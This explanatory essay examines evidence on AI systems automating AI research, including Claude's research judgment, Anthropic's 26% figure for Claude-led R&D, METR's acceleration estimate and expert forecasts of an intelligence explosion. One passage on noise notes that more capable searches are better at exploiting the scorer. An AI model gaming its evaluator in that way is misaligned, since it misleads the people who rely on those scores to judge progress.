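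Some evidence suggests that newer models have better research judgment. Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude "matched" the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If "matched" means that Claude made the better choice, Claude went from parity to a clear advantage in five months, but if it means only that Claude agreed with the human, the increase doesn't show that Claude chose better. The difficult points may also have been ones where people did worse than usual, which would make Claude look better by comparison.

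### Who draws the search space?

The small gains in architecture search and hyperparameter tuning might suggest that better choices don't matter much. If most AI research takes place in search spaces that experts have already filled with good designs, smarter AI would soon have little left to improve.

But those experiments measured only what search added after people had designed the space. Even blind mutation with selection beat random search by a far larger factor when good programs were very rare, as in AutoML-Zero. A cycle of self-improvement would therefore depend heavily on whether AI can design new search spaces once the old ones have few good designs left to find.

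So far, AI systems can direct design well only some of the time. Architecture search spaces built by language models gave results ranging from much better than the experts' space to worse than no search, and the speedrun agents made no progress when they had to propose entirely new optimizers. Later models did better at that task, but the public comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from new ideas and how much from better tuning.

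### Noise and scale

Even an AI that is excellent at choosing which ideas to try has to test them, and because of noise, small improvements take many runs to confirm. Each time the typical improvement halves, the number of runs needed to distinguish it from noise quadruples. In a mature field where most of the remaining gains are small, confirming improvements would therefore use most of the compute, and choosing better ideas would save little of it.

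AI could reduce this cost by finding larger improvements or designing better evaluations. In AIRA2, more reliable scoring improved the research agent's results after 24 hours about twice as much as evolution did. However, more capable searches also need more robust evaluations, because they are better at finding ways to exploit the scorer.

A gain also has to carry over to larger models to produce better AI. Measured on a logarithmic scale, about 73% of the speed-up from Jordan and colleagues' training script carried over to a larger model, compared with only about 36% of the best new optimizers' advantage over AdamW.

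In the bottom row of the earlier table, the multiplier doubles with every doubling of software quality. If 73% of that gain carried over to large models, the multiplier would grow by 66% each time, while the work gets 50% harder. If only 36% carried over, the multiplier would grow by 28%, and progress would slow down. Two examples can't establish a general rate, but they show that a plausible loss in transfer could determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. Companies can avoid adopting changes that fail at scale by testing them on larger models first, as the team behind Lion did, but these tests use near-frontier experiments, which are the hardest input to increase.

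### How much of the work AI does now

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its model development. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task. A separate Claude model then rated the degree of automation on a scale from Epoch AI that runs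 from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

An AI can lead a task in this sense without choosing it. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) describes leading as making more consequential decisions, such as the direction of research. The scale doesn't require that, so the 26% could be mostly experiments that people had already decided to run. Claude also rated its own work, and Anthropic has an interest in the result.

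The 26% doesn't measure a speed-up either. If those tasks had taken 26% of the staff's time and now took none, the same people could do at most 35% more work. Collaboration on the remaining tasks could add more, as could running many agents at once. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August.

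Much of the clearest progress has been in carrying out experiments, which raises $N$. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can rerun the code behind a published paper and check its results. Models solved about 20% of it in 2024 and nearly all of it 15 months later. Thomas Kwa of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has used the growth in Anthropic's code output to estimate how much other work holds engineers back. If coding had taken half their time and progress required coding and other work in fixed proportions, faster coding could at most double the code they produce. A larger increase suggests either that the other work isn't a strict bottleneck or that much of the extra code is of little use. A commenter on Kwa's analysis reported experience of the second possibility, saying that AI lets their team test more product ideas but that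 good ones turn up about as often as before.

METR also spent 11 weeks studying the pace of progress at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

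A doubled pace is consistent with either a fixed multiplier or a growing one. To tell which, METR would have to repeat the measurement as models improve and check whether the pace keeps rising for reasons other than added compute. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is insufficient to forecast where automated AI research is heading, and warns that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

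Experts still disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is. In a November 2026 debate hosted by Patel (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that one will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, whereas Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Patel (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026) is closer to Kokotajlo and expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities isn't huge, and that even Erdil's is high enough to require a serious plan.
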